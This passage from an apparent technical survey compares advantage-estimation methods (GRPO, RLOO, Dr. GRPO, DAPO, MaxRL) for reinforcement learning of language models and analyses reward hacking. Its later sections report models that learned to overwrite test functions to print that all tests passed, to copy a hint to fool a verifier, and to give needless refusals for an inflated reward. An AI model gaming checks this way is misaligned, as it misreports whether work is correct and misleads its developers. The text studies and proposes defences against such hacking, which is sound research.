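A direct test of the baseline supports the neutrality proof. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced GRPO's group mean with either 0, so that the model learned only from correct answers, or 1, so that it learned only from wrong ones. Training used only fresh samples and did not divide by answer length. Both versions matched standard GRPO in single-attempt accuracy. Zhu and colleagues did find a benefit from learning from wrong answers, but they used several updates per batch, and the benefit was largest over 256 attempts.

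On older samples, using a clipped importance ratio matters more than choosing between GRPO's and GSPO's clipping. In another experiment, Hou split each batch of 256 answers into 32 successive updates. Both clipping methods kept accuracy between 52.1 and 53.8 per cent, as good as training on fresh samples. Accuracy was 48.1 and 49.1 per cent in the two runs without an importance ratio, and 48.0 and 46.3 per cent in the two with an unclipped ratio.

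Clipping may not always be enough to allow several updates per batch. Mistral trained a 3-billion-parameter model on batches of 8,192 answers and found that performance dropped with more than two updates per batch. It used one update per batch for its final training.

### A ranking that reverses at 7 billion parameters

The broadest comparison also includes methods that don't use baselines. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) implemented 51 algorithms in one codebase and compared eight of them across Qwen2.5-Instruct models of different sizes. Three of the eight were forms of GRPO. Most of the others, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and its variant SimPO, learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers collected in advance. The table shows the GSM8K accuracy, in per cent, of six of the eight methods.

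| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – |

Among the methods that learn from existing data, SimPO went from worst at 1.5 billion parameters to best at 7 billion, while supervised fine-tuning went from best to worst. Formatting explains part of the reversal, because the 7-billion-parameter model trained with supervised fine-tuning lost 3.9 points on correct answers given in the wrong format. Li did not train the three forms of GRPO above 1.5 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether their ranking changes with scale.

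CISPO's collapse in Li's runs probably reflects the settings or the implementation rather than the method, and it illustrates a risk of giving every method similar settings. Khatri and colleagues rated CISPO the best objective they tested, but they let a token's weight rise to between 4 and 8, whereas Li kept it between 0.8 and 1.2. In Li's runs, clipping affected 73 to 85 per cent of tokens and the KL divergence became undefined.

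Li also compared DPO with 19 alternatives, using five runs each, and none was significantly better after correction for the number of comparisons. The best alternative scored 4.1 points higher than DPO. Li estimates that the design could reliably detect gains as small as 1 point. But the accuracy of the DPO runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the smallest reliably detectable gain is at least 5 points. The experiment makes very large gains unlikely but provides little evidence about modest ones.

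### Why papers on new variants report larger gains

Short runs favour methods that learn quickly. With ScaleRL's usual batch size of 768, the fitted curve makes 70 per cent of its total gain in the first 4,000 GPU-hours. With a batch size of 2,048, the curve makes only 15 per cent of its gain by then, but its ceiling is higher (0.645 rather than 0.610). Someone who stopped the comparison at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong batch size for a long run.

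With few seeds, it is easy to mistake luck for progress. Suppose a team trains ten variants once each, all exactly as good as GRPO, and the results of identical runs have a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of the ten will beat the GRPO run by 1.5 points. Choosing the best checkpoint adds to the problem. In a longer run of Hou's, accuracy peaked at 55.3 per cent and ended 3.3 points lower, a drop almost as large as the range across the four variants.

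Some papers check whether their results hold across random seeds. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026), which proposes a variant called EAPO, based its main results on one fixed seed and then compared methods over three seeds with two Qwen3 models. EAPO led for most of training with the base model, but only in the second half with the other model.

Even repeated runs can give misleading results if the software ignores the seed. Li found that PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which sets the order of training data, uses seed 0 unless the developer passes it another, so runs that were meant to be independent had been identical. After Li corrected this, DPO's accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters changed from 51.2 per cent in every run to an average of 49.1, and two runs at 3 billion parameters scored 16.5 and 12.4.

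Repeated attempts at the same few problems also provide less evidence than the same number of attempts at different problems. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a web agent on 11 tasks. One configuration beat the starting model with a p-value of 0.001 when the analysis treated every attempt as independent, but the result was no longer significant when it grouped attempts by task. Six further training runs averaged 49.7 per cent, against 49.1 before training. On the AIME, 32 attempts at each of 30 problems likewise provide less evidence than 960 independent tests would.

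A comparison can favour either variant if it doesn't tune the learning rate separately for each. Dividing by the group's standard deviation at least doubles the advantages, so a learning rate that suits GRPO may be too low for Dr. GRPO. AdamW offsets some of this difference because it divides each parameter's average gradient by its recent typical size plus a small constant, commonly $10^{-8}$. Halving the gradients shrinks the step by only 1 per cent if they are around $10^{-6}$, but by a third if they are around $10^{-8}$. Khatri and colleagues lowered the constant to $10^{-15}$ to avoid such distortions.

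Many papers test only Qwen models on mathematics, where even random rewards have sometimes raised scores. Liu, Liu and colleagues used only Qwen3 and warn that their conclusions may not hold for other model families. In Li's study, the methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K, the source of the training problems, but by only 0.5 on the harder MATH set.

### What developers report using

Published recipes have moved away from GRPO's original choices in different ways. The table's row for DeepSeek-R1 follows Khatri and colleagues' reconstruction. Lite PPO, the combination that Liu, Liu and colleagues recommend for base models, outperformed both GRPO and DAPO in their tests. All five recipes use the group mean as the baseline.

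| Recipe | Standard deviation | Token average | Uniform groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Group | Per answer | Kept |
| DAPO | Group | Over the group | Replaced |
| Magistral | Minibatch | Over the group | Excluded |
| Lite PPO | Batch | Over the group | Kept |
| ScaleRL | Batch | Over the group | Excluded |

The last three agree on the divisor and the token average, but they are not fully independent. The ScaleRL paper cites *Magistral*, and Jian Hu, a co-author of the Lite PPO paper, is also the first author of *REINFORCE++*, which recommended the same baseline and divisor.

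A batch-wide divisor suits Mistral's reward, which includes small bonuses. A correct answer earns 1, plus 0.1 if the problem, reasoning and answer are all in the same language. If all eight answers in a group are correct and seven earn the bonus, dividing by a minibatch standard deviation of 0.4 gives the eighth an advantage of −0.22. GRPO divides by the group's own standard deviation, which gives −2.65. Mistral also removed the KL penalty and raised the upper clipping bound, adjusting it between 0.26 and 0.28 during training to keep the model's entropy stable.

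Mistral tried to reduce the number of uniform groups by rewarding programs for the share of tests they passed. Compared with pass-or-fail rewards, training a 24-billion-parameter model this way discarded a third as much data, but accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was 2 per cent lower. *Magistral* suggests that partial rewards may give a false signal for incorrect programs.

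At least one developer has kept the critic. According to Khatri and colleagues, ByteDance used VAPO, which has a critic, to train the large models described in its Seed1.5-Thinking report, and excluded uniform groups. They report that MiniMax-M1 was trained with CISPO, averaging the loss over each prompt's tokens and excluding uniform groups. These accounts date from 2025, and the companies may train their newer models differently.

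Training libraries also shape what developers use. Liu, Liu and colleagues published settings for Alibaba's open library ROLL that specify REINFORCE advantages, eight answers per prompt, one pass over each batch and no KL penalty. A library's code may not match the formula in a paper, as with the five libraries that divided PPO's loss by answer length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook for practitioners, recommends starting with plain GRPO and changing it only in response to a problem. It suggests Dr. GRPO if answers keep growing or easy prompts dominate, dynamic sampling if uniform groups become common, and a higher upper clipping bound if entropy falls early. It calls RLOO "slightly cleaner, not different in kind".

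The leading closed laboratories publish much less. Khatri and colleagues point out that OpenAI released no details of how it trained o1, the model that established large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. They add that even the companies that describe their training recipes rarely publish extensive experiments showing that their choices beat the alternatives.

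## How advantage estimation affects reward hacking

Suppose a group of eight answers contains one correct program, one program that passes the tests by printing the expected outputs, and six genuine attempts that fail. The verifier gives the first two a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The correct program and the hack get the same advantage, which is +1.73 under GRPO, +0.75 under Dr. GRPO, +0.86 under RLOO and +3 under MaxRL. No choice of baseline or divisor can give them different advantages, because all these methods compute the advantage from the rewards alone. A critic may give their tokens different advantages, but it learned its predictions from the same rewards.

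Advantage estimation rules that use more than the reward can distinguish a hack from an honest solution that earns the same reward, but they may favour the hack. GRPO's division by length does so whenever the hack is shorter. UCPO favours rare accepted answers, so it would strengthen a hack that is still rare.

### When the hacked share grows

The ratio of hacks to correct answers can change during training even when both get the same advantage. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. They divide answers into correct ones ($G$), hacks ($H$), which are wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and rejected ones ($N$). They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and that training follows the exact gradient of the pass rate in tiny steps.

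Let $p_G$ and $p_H$ be the probabilities of a correct answer and a hack, so the pass rate is $p = p_G + p_H$ and the hacked share of accepted answers is $q = p_H/p$. Let $M_G$, $M_H$ and $M_N$ be the average score functions of the three kinds of answer. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p(1-p)\Big((M_H-M_G)\cdot(M_G-M_N) + q\,\lVert M_H-M_G\rVert^2\Big).$$

The hacked share grows when the large bracket is positive. Its first term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. The second term, the hack bias, is never negative. It grows with $q$ because hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers.

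In the simplest case, a prompt has one answer of each kind and each answer has its own logit. The right-hand side is then $(1-p)(p_H-p_G)$, so the hacked share grows if the hack is already more likely than the correct answer and shrinks if it is less likely. The same self-reinforcement makes a policy's correct answers more alike.

A growing share of hacks doesn't necessarily reduce correctness at first, because the pass rate is rising too. The probability of a correct answer is $p(1-q)$, where $p$ is the pass rate and $q$ is the hacked share of accepted answers. It falls only when the shift towards hacks lowers it by more than the higher pass rate raises it. Moya and colleagues simulated this with small policies that started with a pass rate of two-thirds. When hacks made up 10 per cent of accepted answers at the start, correctness rose throughout. At 30 per cent it rose and then fell, and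 at 50 per cent it fell from the beginning.

They then tested a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task in which it had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits by given rules. The verifier checked only the last two of the twelve digits in the answer. Every prompt included a hint with the correct last pair but a wrong beginning, so the model could hack the reward by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, each with two prompts and eight answers per prompt, the pass rate on test prompts had risen from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while correctness had fallen from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. All five runs showed the same pattern.

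The researchers had taught the model to copy the hint before reinforcement learning began, and hacks already outnumbered correct answers, at 39.1 per cent to 30.5 per cent. The experiment therefore shows how fast training can amplify a known hack, not how often a policy would find one by itself. The damage is also hard to undo, because at a pass rate of 99.4 per cent, all the answers get the same reward in about 95 per cent of groups of 8, which leaves almost no signal that could restore the correct answers.

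### Why the rewards cannot identify the hacks

Moya and colleagues prove that no algorithm can be guaranteed to detect and reverse the problem if it uses only the prompts, answers, rewards and quantities computed from them, such as probabilities and gradients.

Suppose a test suite accepts two kinds of program, A and B, where one kind is correct and the other is a hack. The verifier returns the same rewards whichever kind is correct, so the training record is also the same. An update that makes only B less likely reduces hacking if B is the hack, but reduces correct answers if A is the hack. More data from the same verifier cannot show which kind is correct.

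The argument applies to baselines, clipping and KL penalties. Moya and colleagues illustrate it with gradient regularisation, which penalises large reward gradients. They analysed one simulated training run under two opposite assumptions about which accepted answers were correct. The strongest penalty reduced hacks without reducing correct answers during less than a quarter of the run under one assumption, and at no point under the other.

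The theorem rules out a guarantee, but developers can still succeed in particular cases by using knowledge that the rewards don't contain. For example, a developer who knows that real solutions to a task need at least fifty lines of code can exclude some possible worlds. A KL penalty can also help if the original model rarely hacked.

### Adding information through audits

An audit checks whether an accepted answer is really correct. Moya and colleagues use the results to estimate the gradient of the hack probability, $\nabla p_H$, and subtract this estimate from the update. Subtracting exactly $\nabla p_H$ from the gradient of the pass rate leaves $\nabla p_G$, the gradient that a perfect verifier would give, so the audit in effect corrects the reward.

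Their main method, projected audit correction, first removes the part of $\nabla p_H$ that points along the gradient of the pass rate. The correction therefore doesn't change how fast the pass rate is currently growing, so any probability that hacks lose goes to correct answers. It works only if it outweighs the push towards hacks from the verifier's rewards.

Auditing every accepted answer takes a lot of resources. If the algorithm instead audits each one with probability $\rho$ and counts every hack it finds $1/\rho$ times, the estimate stays correct on average but becomes noisier. The table shows the results on test prompts for the digit task, averaged over five runs.

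| Training | Audits per run | Correct answers | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 0 | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 293 | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 72 | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The simpler correction without projection eventually did equally well, with 98.4 per cent correct answers under full auditing. Projection mainly helped early on. After five rounds, 85.0 per cent of answers to a separate set of prompts were correct with projection, compared with 65.6 per cent without it.

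The corrected runs also made larger and more frequent updates, because the correction had a minimum step size and kept updating the model when GRPO stopped because all responses in a group had the same reward. This may have sped up the recovery, but it doesn't explain why GRPO moved in the wrong direction.

Random auditing worked because it could catch any hack. In simulations with a fixed set of audited answers, if the set included only a small fraction of the hacks, they remained common.

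### The same path at different speeds

Baselines and divisors can still affect how quickly hacks spread. By Davis and Recht's result, Dr. GRPO, RLOO, GRPO and MaxRL all follow the gradient of the pass rate on any single prompt. If the steps are very small, the samples are fresh, and the loss has no KL penalty or division by length, all four therefore move the policy along the same path at different speeds. At the same pass rate, they have the same hacked share. A method that shows less hacking after a fixed number of updates may simply have learned less.

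With many prompts, the paths can diverge because the methods weight prompts differently. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is a hack and the other seven are honest failures. The last column compares this prompt's multiplier with the multiplier for an evenly split group.

| Method | Advantage of the hack | Update relative to an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | +0.875 | 0.44 |
| GRPO | +2.65 | 0.66 |
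| MaxRL | +7 | 1.75 |

Compared with Dr. GRPO, GRPO gives the prompt 1.5 times as much relative weight, and MaxRL gives it four times as much.

These differences add up over training. For example, consider a one-parameter policy that either hacks or fails without hacking, starts with a hacking rate of 1 per cent, and samples groups of 8. The learning rates are set so that all methods make the same average update at a pass rate of 50 per cent. Compared with Dr. GRPO, the hacking rate then reaches 50 per cent in about a quarter fewer updates under GRPO and about two-thirds fewer under MaxRL.

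The calculation would be the same for a rare correct solution, so these methods can help on hard problems. Giving hard prompts extra weight is risky when the policy cannot solve them honestly and only a hack earns reward. Hacking is also most likely to rebound when the policy rarely earns reward honestly. If the policy then uses the hack on easier prompts, the hack may replace correct answers there.

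### An extreme reward for refusing

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) compared GRPO, RLOO and DAPO by training Qwen3-VL models, which answer questions about images, with a reward designed to invite hacking. The exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earned +5, whether or not the question was harmful. Other answers containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned +1, and most of the rest earned −1. Answers of more than 15 words lost further points. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged which answers were hacks, such as needless refusals.

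| Method | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 67.2% | 48.5% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 48–53% at all sizes | | |
| RLOO | 67–68% at all sizes | | |

Yao and colleagues conclude that GRPO is the safest choice when the reward may be unreliable. They argue that its normalisation dilutes extreme rewards, while RLOO passes them on in full. Calculating the advantages supports this description of the updates. If one of eight answers is the +5 sentence and the others earn −1, the sentence has an advantage of +6 under RLOO and +2.65 under GRPO. If the group is evenly split, the advantages are +3.43 and +1. RLOO's advantages are therefore two to three times as large, and the length penalty can widen the gap.

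But this may show only that GRPO learned more slowly. All methods used the same learning rate and made two passes over 500 prompts. RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest. Since the reward depends almost entirely on using one sentence, a policy with a lower reward must use that sentence less often or write longer answers. The experiment also offered no honest way to earn +5 on a harmless question, so it could not test whether GRPO favours honest solutions over hacks.

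RLOO's steady 67 to 68 per cent also suggests this. A policy that always gives the same refusal would be marked as hacking only on questions it should have answered, which would limit its hacking rate. RLOO at every size, and DAPO at the smallest, may have reached that limit while GRPO was still approaching it. A fairer comparison would tune the learning rate for each method and measure hacking at equal reward.

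RLOO differed not only in step size but also in including the KL penalty in the reward, and Yao and colleagues mention no repeated runs. An optimizer such as AdamW would cancel part of the difference in gradient size. Step size also doesn't explain the results for DAPO, which divides by the standard deviation as GRPO does. At 2 billion parameters, models trained with DAPO hacked as much as those trained with RLOO. Yao and colleagues attribute DAPO's improvement at larger sizes to its separate upper and lower clipping bounds, but they list a single clipping range of 0.2 in their settings.

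Changing the reward had an effect of similar size. In separate experiments with GRPO, one reward checked only whether the model answered or refused. Adding a comparison with a reference answer to this reward reduced the hacking rate from 42.6 to 25.5 per cent for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 18.3 to 11.9 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model. Adding a further bonus for naming objects in the image, checked by keyword matching, raised the rates to 27.7 and 14.1 per cent.

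### Image generation without the division

Experiments with image generators suggest the opposite conclusion about GRPO's division. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise. One reward measured how accurately text-recognition software could read the requested words in an image. The policy learned to produce readable text in noisy images with blurred backgrounds.

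The table shows the results after 600 training steps. The metrics in the last four rows were not part of the reward. Three are scores from models that rate images, and the other, diversity, measures how much images for the same prompt differ.

| Measure | Before training | GRPO | GRPO without division | Without division, with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy (the reward) | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
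| Aesthetic score | 5.07 | 4.67 | 4.88 | 5.08 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 8.11 | 8.32 | 9.89 |
| Diversity | 21.84 | 18.15 | 19.37 | 21.32 |

Removing the division recovered only about half of the loss in aesthetic score, a third of the loss in diversity and 13 per cent of the loss in HPSv3. With a second reward, for showing the right objects in the right number and position, the improvement was smaller on some measures. HPSv3 rose only from 6.73 to 6.91, far below the original 9.70. In the text experiment, the KL penalty protected quality much better than removing the division did, but it lowered text accuracy.

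He et al. explain that similar images often get nearly equal scores, so dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies meaningless differences, just as it magnifies noise in a reward model's scores. In their groups of 24, if 23 images have the same text accuracy and one misses a single letter, that image gets an advantage of −4.8, the same as if its text were unreadable. This pushes the policy to remove the last small errors in the text, even if everything the reward doesn't measure gets worse.

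### A possible reconciliation

The two results may be compatible because dividing by the standard deviation shrinks updates when the standard deviation is above 1 and enlarges them when it is below 1. In the refusal experiment, a mixed group with rewards of +5 and −1 has a standard deviation of 2 to 3, so the division weakens the push towards the hack. Text accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5 and can be close to zero, and dividing by it amplifies small differences in accuracy.

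This suggests the hypothesis that dividing by the standard deviation reduces hacking when the hack earns an unusually large reward, and increases it when the policy can gain only by exploiting small differences. Neither paper tested this. One test would be to repeat Yao and colleagues' experiment with all rewards divided by 100. GRPO's advantages would stay the same, while RLOO's would be 100 times smaller. If RLOO then hacked less than GRPO, step size would be the likely cause of the original result.

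In the image results, text accuracy was almost the same with and without division by each group's standard deviation, so overall speed is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The relative weight of groups with nearly equal scores may matter more. These results need a slightly different test, which is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This would keep the average update size similar without magnifying those groups. Even if both tests supported the hypothesis, it would not explain DAPO's high hacking rate at 2 billion parameters.

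### Random errors and the noise threshold

Not every verifier error invites a hack. If errors are random, the policy has no trick to learn, and training can often tolerate many of them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a threshold for this case. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the policy answers correctly with probability $c$, then

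$$\mathbb{E}(r) = \text{TPR}\cdot c + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-c), \qquad \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}(r) = (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\nabla_\theta\, c.$$

Youden's index is $J = \text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$. If $J$ is positive, raising the expected reward also raises correctness. If $J$ is zero, the rewards contain no information about correctness, and if it is negative, training makes the policy worse. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the update but not its sign.

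Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems with GRPO and groups of 8. They ran the real tests, then randomly changed some of the results. The model solved 12.8 per cent of validation problems before training. The table shows its accuracy after two passes over the data, averaged over five runs.

| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $J$ | Accuracy |
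|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The threshold is clearly visible. Rad and colleagues also predict that random errors slow learning without changing its final outcome, as long as $J$ stays positive. The runs are consistent with this but too short to confirm it, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped.

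With $J = 0.3$, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting correct ones. One possible reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which enlarges the update more when that deviation is small. On a prompt with 13 per cent correct answers, the verifier that rejects most correct answers accepts 4 per cent of all answers, while the one that accepts most wrong answers accepts 74 per cent. Rewards from the first verifier therefore have a smaller standard deviation. Its average update is about a quarter larger than the second verifier's with groups of 8, and 2.3 times as large with very large groups. Without the division, the average updates would be the same. Rad and colleagues' formula for the final stage of training instead predicts faster progress when the verifier accepts every correct answer, but these runs were far from that stage.

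### When the same error recurs

The threshold assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. A hack breaks this assumption. Suppose a verifier accepts 95 per cent of correct answers, 2 per cent of ordinary wrong answers and all wrong answers that use a certain trick. If 3 per cent of wrong answers use the trick at first, the false-positive rate is about 5 per cent and $J$ is 0.90, which looks excellent. But answers that use the trick have a higher expected reward than correct answers. If training makes the trick more common, until 95 per cent of wrong answers use it, the false-positive rate reaches 95 per cent and $J$ falls to about zero.

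An average error rate measured before training can therefore miss a serious weakness. Maximising the reward is only sure to favour correct answers if the verifier accepts them more often than every kind of wrong answer the policy might learn. In Moya and colleagues' setting, the verifier accepts hacks and correct answers equally often, so even a perfectly maximised reward favours neither. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may change as the policy does, but kept them fixed in their experiments.

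Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared several patterns of random error. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests. In the main experiment, they swapped passes and fails throughout some groups. The average score late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the error-free 89.0 per cent when they did this to up to 20 per cent of groups. It was 2 points lower at 30 per cent and dropped substantially at 40 per cent. These averages are uncertain. At 20 per cent, the 95 per cent interval for the change in score runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so the loss could be larger than 1 point.

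Reversing every result in a group is an unusually mild form of error. It changes the sign of each advantage but not its size, so if 20 per cent of groups are reversed, the average advantage is still 60 per cent of its correct value. A group whose answers all have the same result stays uniform when reversed, so it still causes no update. If each answer's result can instead be reversed independently, an error rate of 10 per cent turns an all-wrong group of 8 into a mixed one 57 per cent of the time. The advantages in that mixed group come entirely from the errors, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies them.

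The results at an error rate of 10 per cent fit this explanation. The best score during training was 90.0 per cent without errors. It fell to 89.1 per cent when Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of whole groups, but to 86.4 per cent when they reversed the results of individual answers and 85.4 per cent when they reversed individual test results. The last two figures come from only two runs each.

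Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so their experiments do not model persistent errors that a policy could learn to exploit. They came closer to modelling such errors when they replaced the tests with language models that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. The best score was 87.1 per cent with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 per cent with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each result comes from a single run, and the judges differed both in how often they erred and in which programs they misjudged. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the policy learned to exploit the weaker judge or merely received less accurate rewards.

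## Changing advantages to suppress reward hacking

Audits can identify which accepted answers are hacks, but someone has to check each audited answer. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead adjust rewards or advantages automatically, just before the update. They base the adjustment on the policy's hidden states, the reward model's internal features, a sample of labelled answers or a reference answer. The source a method uses limits which hacks it can catch.

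### Rewriting the tests in three phases

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A program received a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also overwrite the test function, although no prompt suggested this.

From the first update, many answers replaced the tests, but most of these hacks failed because the models wrote new test cases that their own programs couldn't pass. Between about the 10th and 25th updates, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time with a function that just printed a message saying all tests had passed. This hack soon dominated training. Both models showed the same three phases with five random seeds.

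Two experiments link the rebound to a lack of reward from honest solutions. On easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving problems honestly and never rebounded, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still rebounded. Wu and Tang then limited how many of the 256 answers per update could contribute to the gradient as correct solutions. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, the rebound came earlier in both models.

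GRPO's advantages help explain this. If one hack succeeds in a group of 16 and the other answers only compile, the hack gets an advantage of +3.87. If eight honest solutions also pass, they and the hack each get only +0.88. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase taught the models what a passable output looks like, but they didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that a model that occasionally rewrites the tests will eventually print a success message by chance, and GRPO then strongly reinforces the hack.

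### A shortcut score

Wu and Tang's Advantage Modification uses the policy's hidden states, the vectors that the model computes while processing text. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. In one pair, the first sentence describes a plan to close support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closed tickets, and the second describes a plan to fix the underlying problem. Averaging the difference between the two sentences' hidden states over 60 of the pairs gives a "shortcut" direction $d$. An answer with hidden state $h_i$ has the score $s_i = h_i \cdot d$.

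When one hack and one other answer were chosen at random, the hack had the higher score 97 per cent of the time. For directions representing wordiness, formality and code style, the figure was only 51 to 57 per cent, close to chance. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated also tracked hacking less closely.

Moya and colleagues' theorem covers anything computed from prompts, answers and rewards, including hidden states. Advantage Modification adds sentence pairs in which people have marked one plan as a shortcut and the other as honest.

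The algorithm standardises the scores within each group and penalises only answers with above-average scores:

$$z_i = \frac{s_i-\bar s}{\max(\text{sd}(s),\,0.1)}, \qquad
\begin{aligned}
\text{additive:}\quad & r_i' = r_i - \alpha\,\max(z_i,0) \\
\text{multiplicative:}\quad & r_i' = r_i\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\big)\ \text{ if } z_i>0.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is one-sided so that answers with low scores don't earn a bonus. (One passage of the paper takes $h_i$ from the end of the prompt, but then all answers in a group would have the same score and none would be penalised.)

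GRPO normalises the rewards after the penalty. Suppose a group contains two successful hacks with $z = 1$ and two honest failures with $z = -1$.

| Penalty | Reward, hack | Reward, honest failure | Advantage, hack | Advantage, honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| Additive, α = 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| Multiplicative, α = 1 | 0.94 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| Multiplicative, α = 2 | −1.62 | 0.5 | −1 | +1 |
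| Multiplicative, α = 2, applied to the advantages | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.46 | −1 |

The penalty has to come before normalisation because, as the last row shows, applying it afterwards would still push honest failures down harder than hacks. But this order alone isn't enough. If the hack still has the higher reward after the penalty, normalisation restores its full advantage in this group, as the second and third rows show.

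This fits the results for different values of $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 in the multiplicative form reduced Phi's hacking rate from 84.0 to 24.9 per cent, and larger values changed little. At $\alpha = 2$, the formula makes the reward negative, rather than just smaller, for every answer with an above-average score, including honest solutions whose scores happen to be slightly above average. If every answer in a group is a hack, the score can only rank the hacks against each other.

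### Against a judge and against steering

The table compares the methods after training with access to the tests. Wu and Tang measured hacking with this access and accuracy without it.

| Method | Phi, hacking | Phi, accuracy | Llama, hacking | Llama, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Steering during generation | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from an AI judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
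| Advantage Modification, additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Advantage Modification, multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

Steering removes the shortcut direction from the hidden states while the model generates training answers. The AI judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, received a general question about whether an answer exploited the evaluator. Only the multiplicative penalty did better than the judge. With the same shortcut score, changing the formula from additive to multiplicative reduced Phi's hacking rate by 40 points, while the multiplicative version beat the judge by only 7 points. The formula may therefore matter more than the detector, and a fairer comparison would use the judge's verdicts in the multiplicative formula.

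The multiplicative penalty also reduced hacking from 79.0 to 18.1 per cent with Qwen3-4B and from 75.2 to 16.0 per cent with Qwen3-8B, but these experiments didn't include the judge. When Phi and Llama had no access to the tests during training, the penalty barely affected their accuracy on LeetCode, which went from 15.2 to 15.0 per cent for Phi and stayed at 6.8 per cent for Llama.

### How easily an advantage changes sign

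Even without tampering, a learned reward model can be wrong and may score a bad answer above the group mean. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) measure the smallest error in the reward model that could flip an advantage's sign.

Most reward models turn an answer into a feature vector $h$ and compute the reward in a final layer as $w\cdot h + b$. With the group mean $\bar h$ of the features, a mean-centred advantage, as in Dr. GRPO, is

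$$A_j = w\cdot(h_j-\bar h).$$

If the weights $w$ are wrong by $\delta$, the advantage changes by $\delta\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$, which is at most $\lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert$. The smallest error that can change the sign is therefore

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}.$$

Ono and colleagues call this the certified sign-preservation radius. It is small if the advantage is close to zero or if the answer's features are far from the group's average. It equals the length of $w$ times the absolute cosine of the angle between $w$ and $h_j-\bar h$, so the advantage's sign is easy to flip when an answer differs from the others mainly in ways that barely affect the reward model's score.

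Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by

$$1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta_j},$$

which gives the worst-case advantage if the weights may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of +0.5, with feature distances of 1 and 4 from the mean. Their radii are 0.5 and 0.125. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, their advantages become +0.3 and −0.3.

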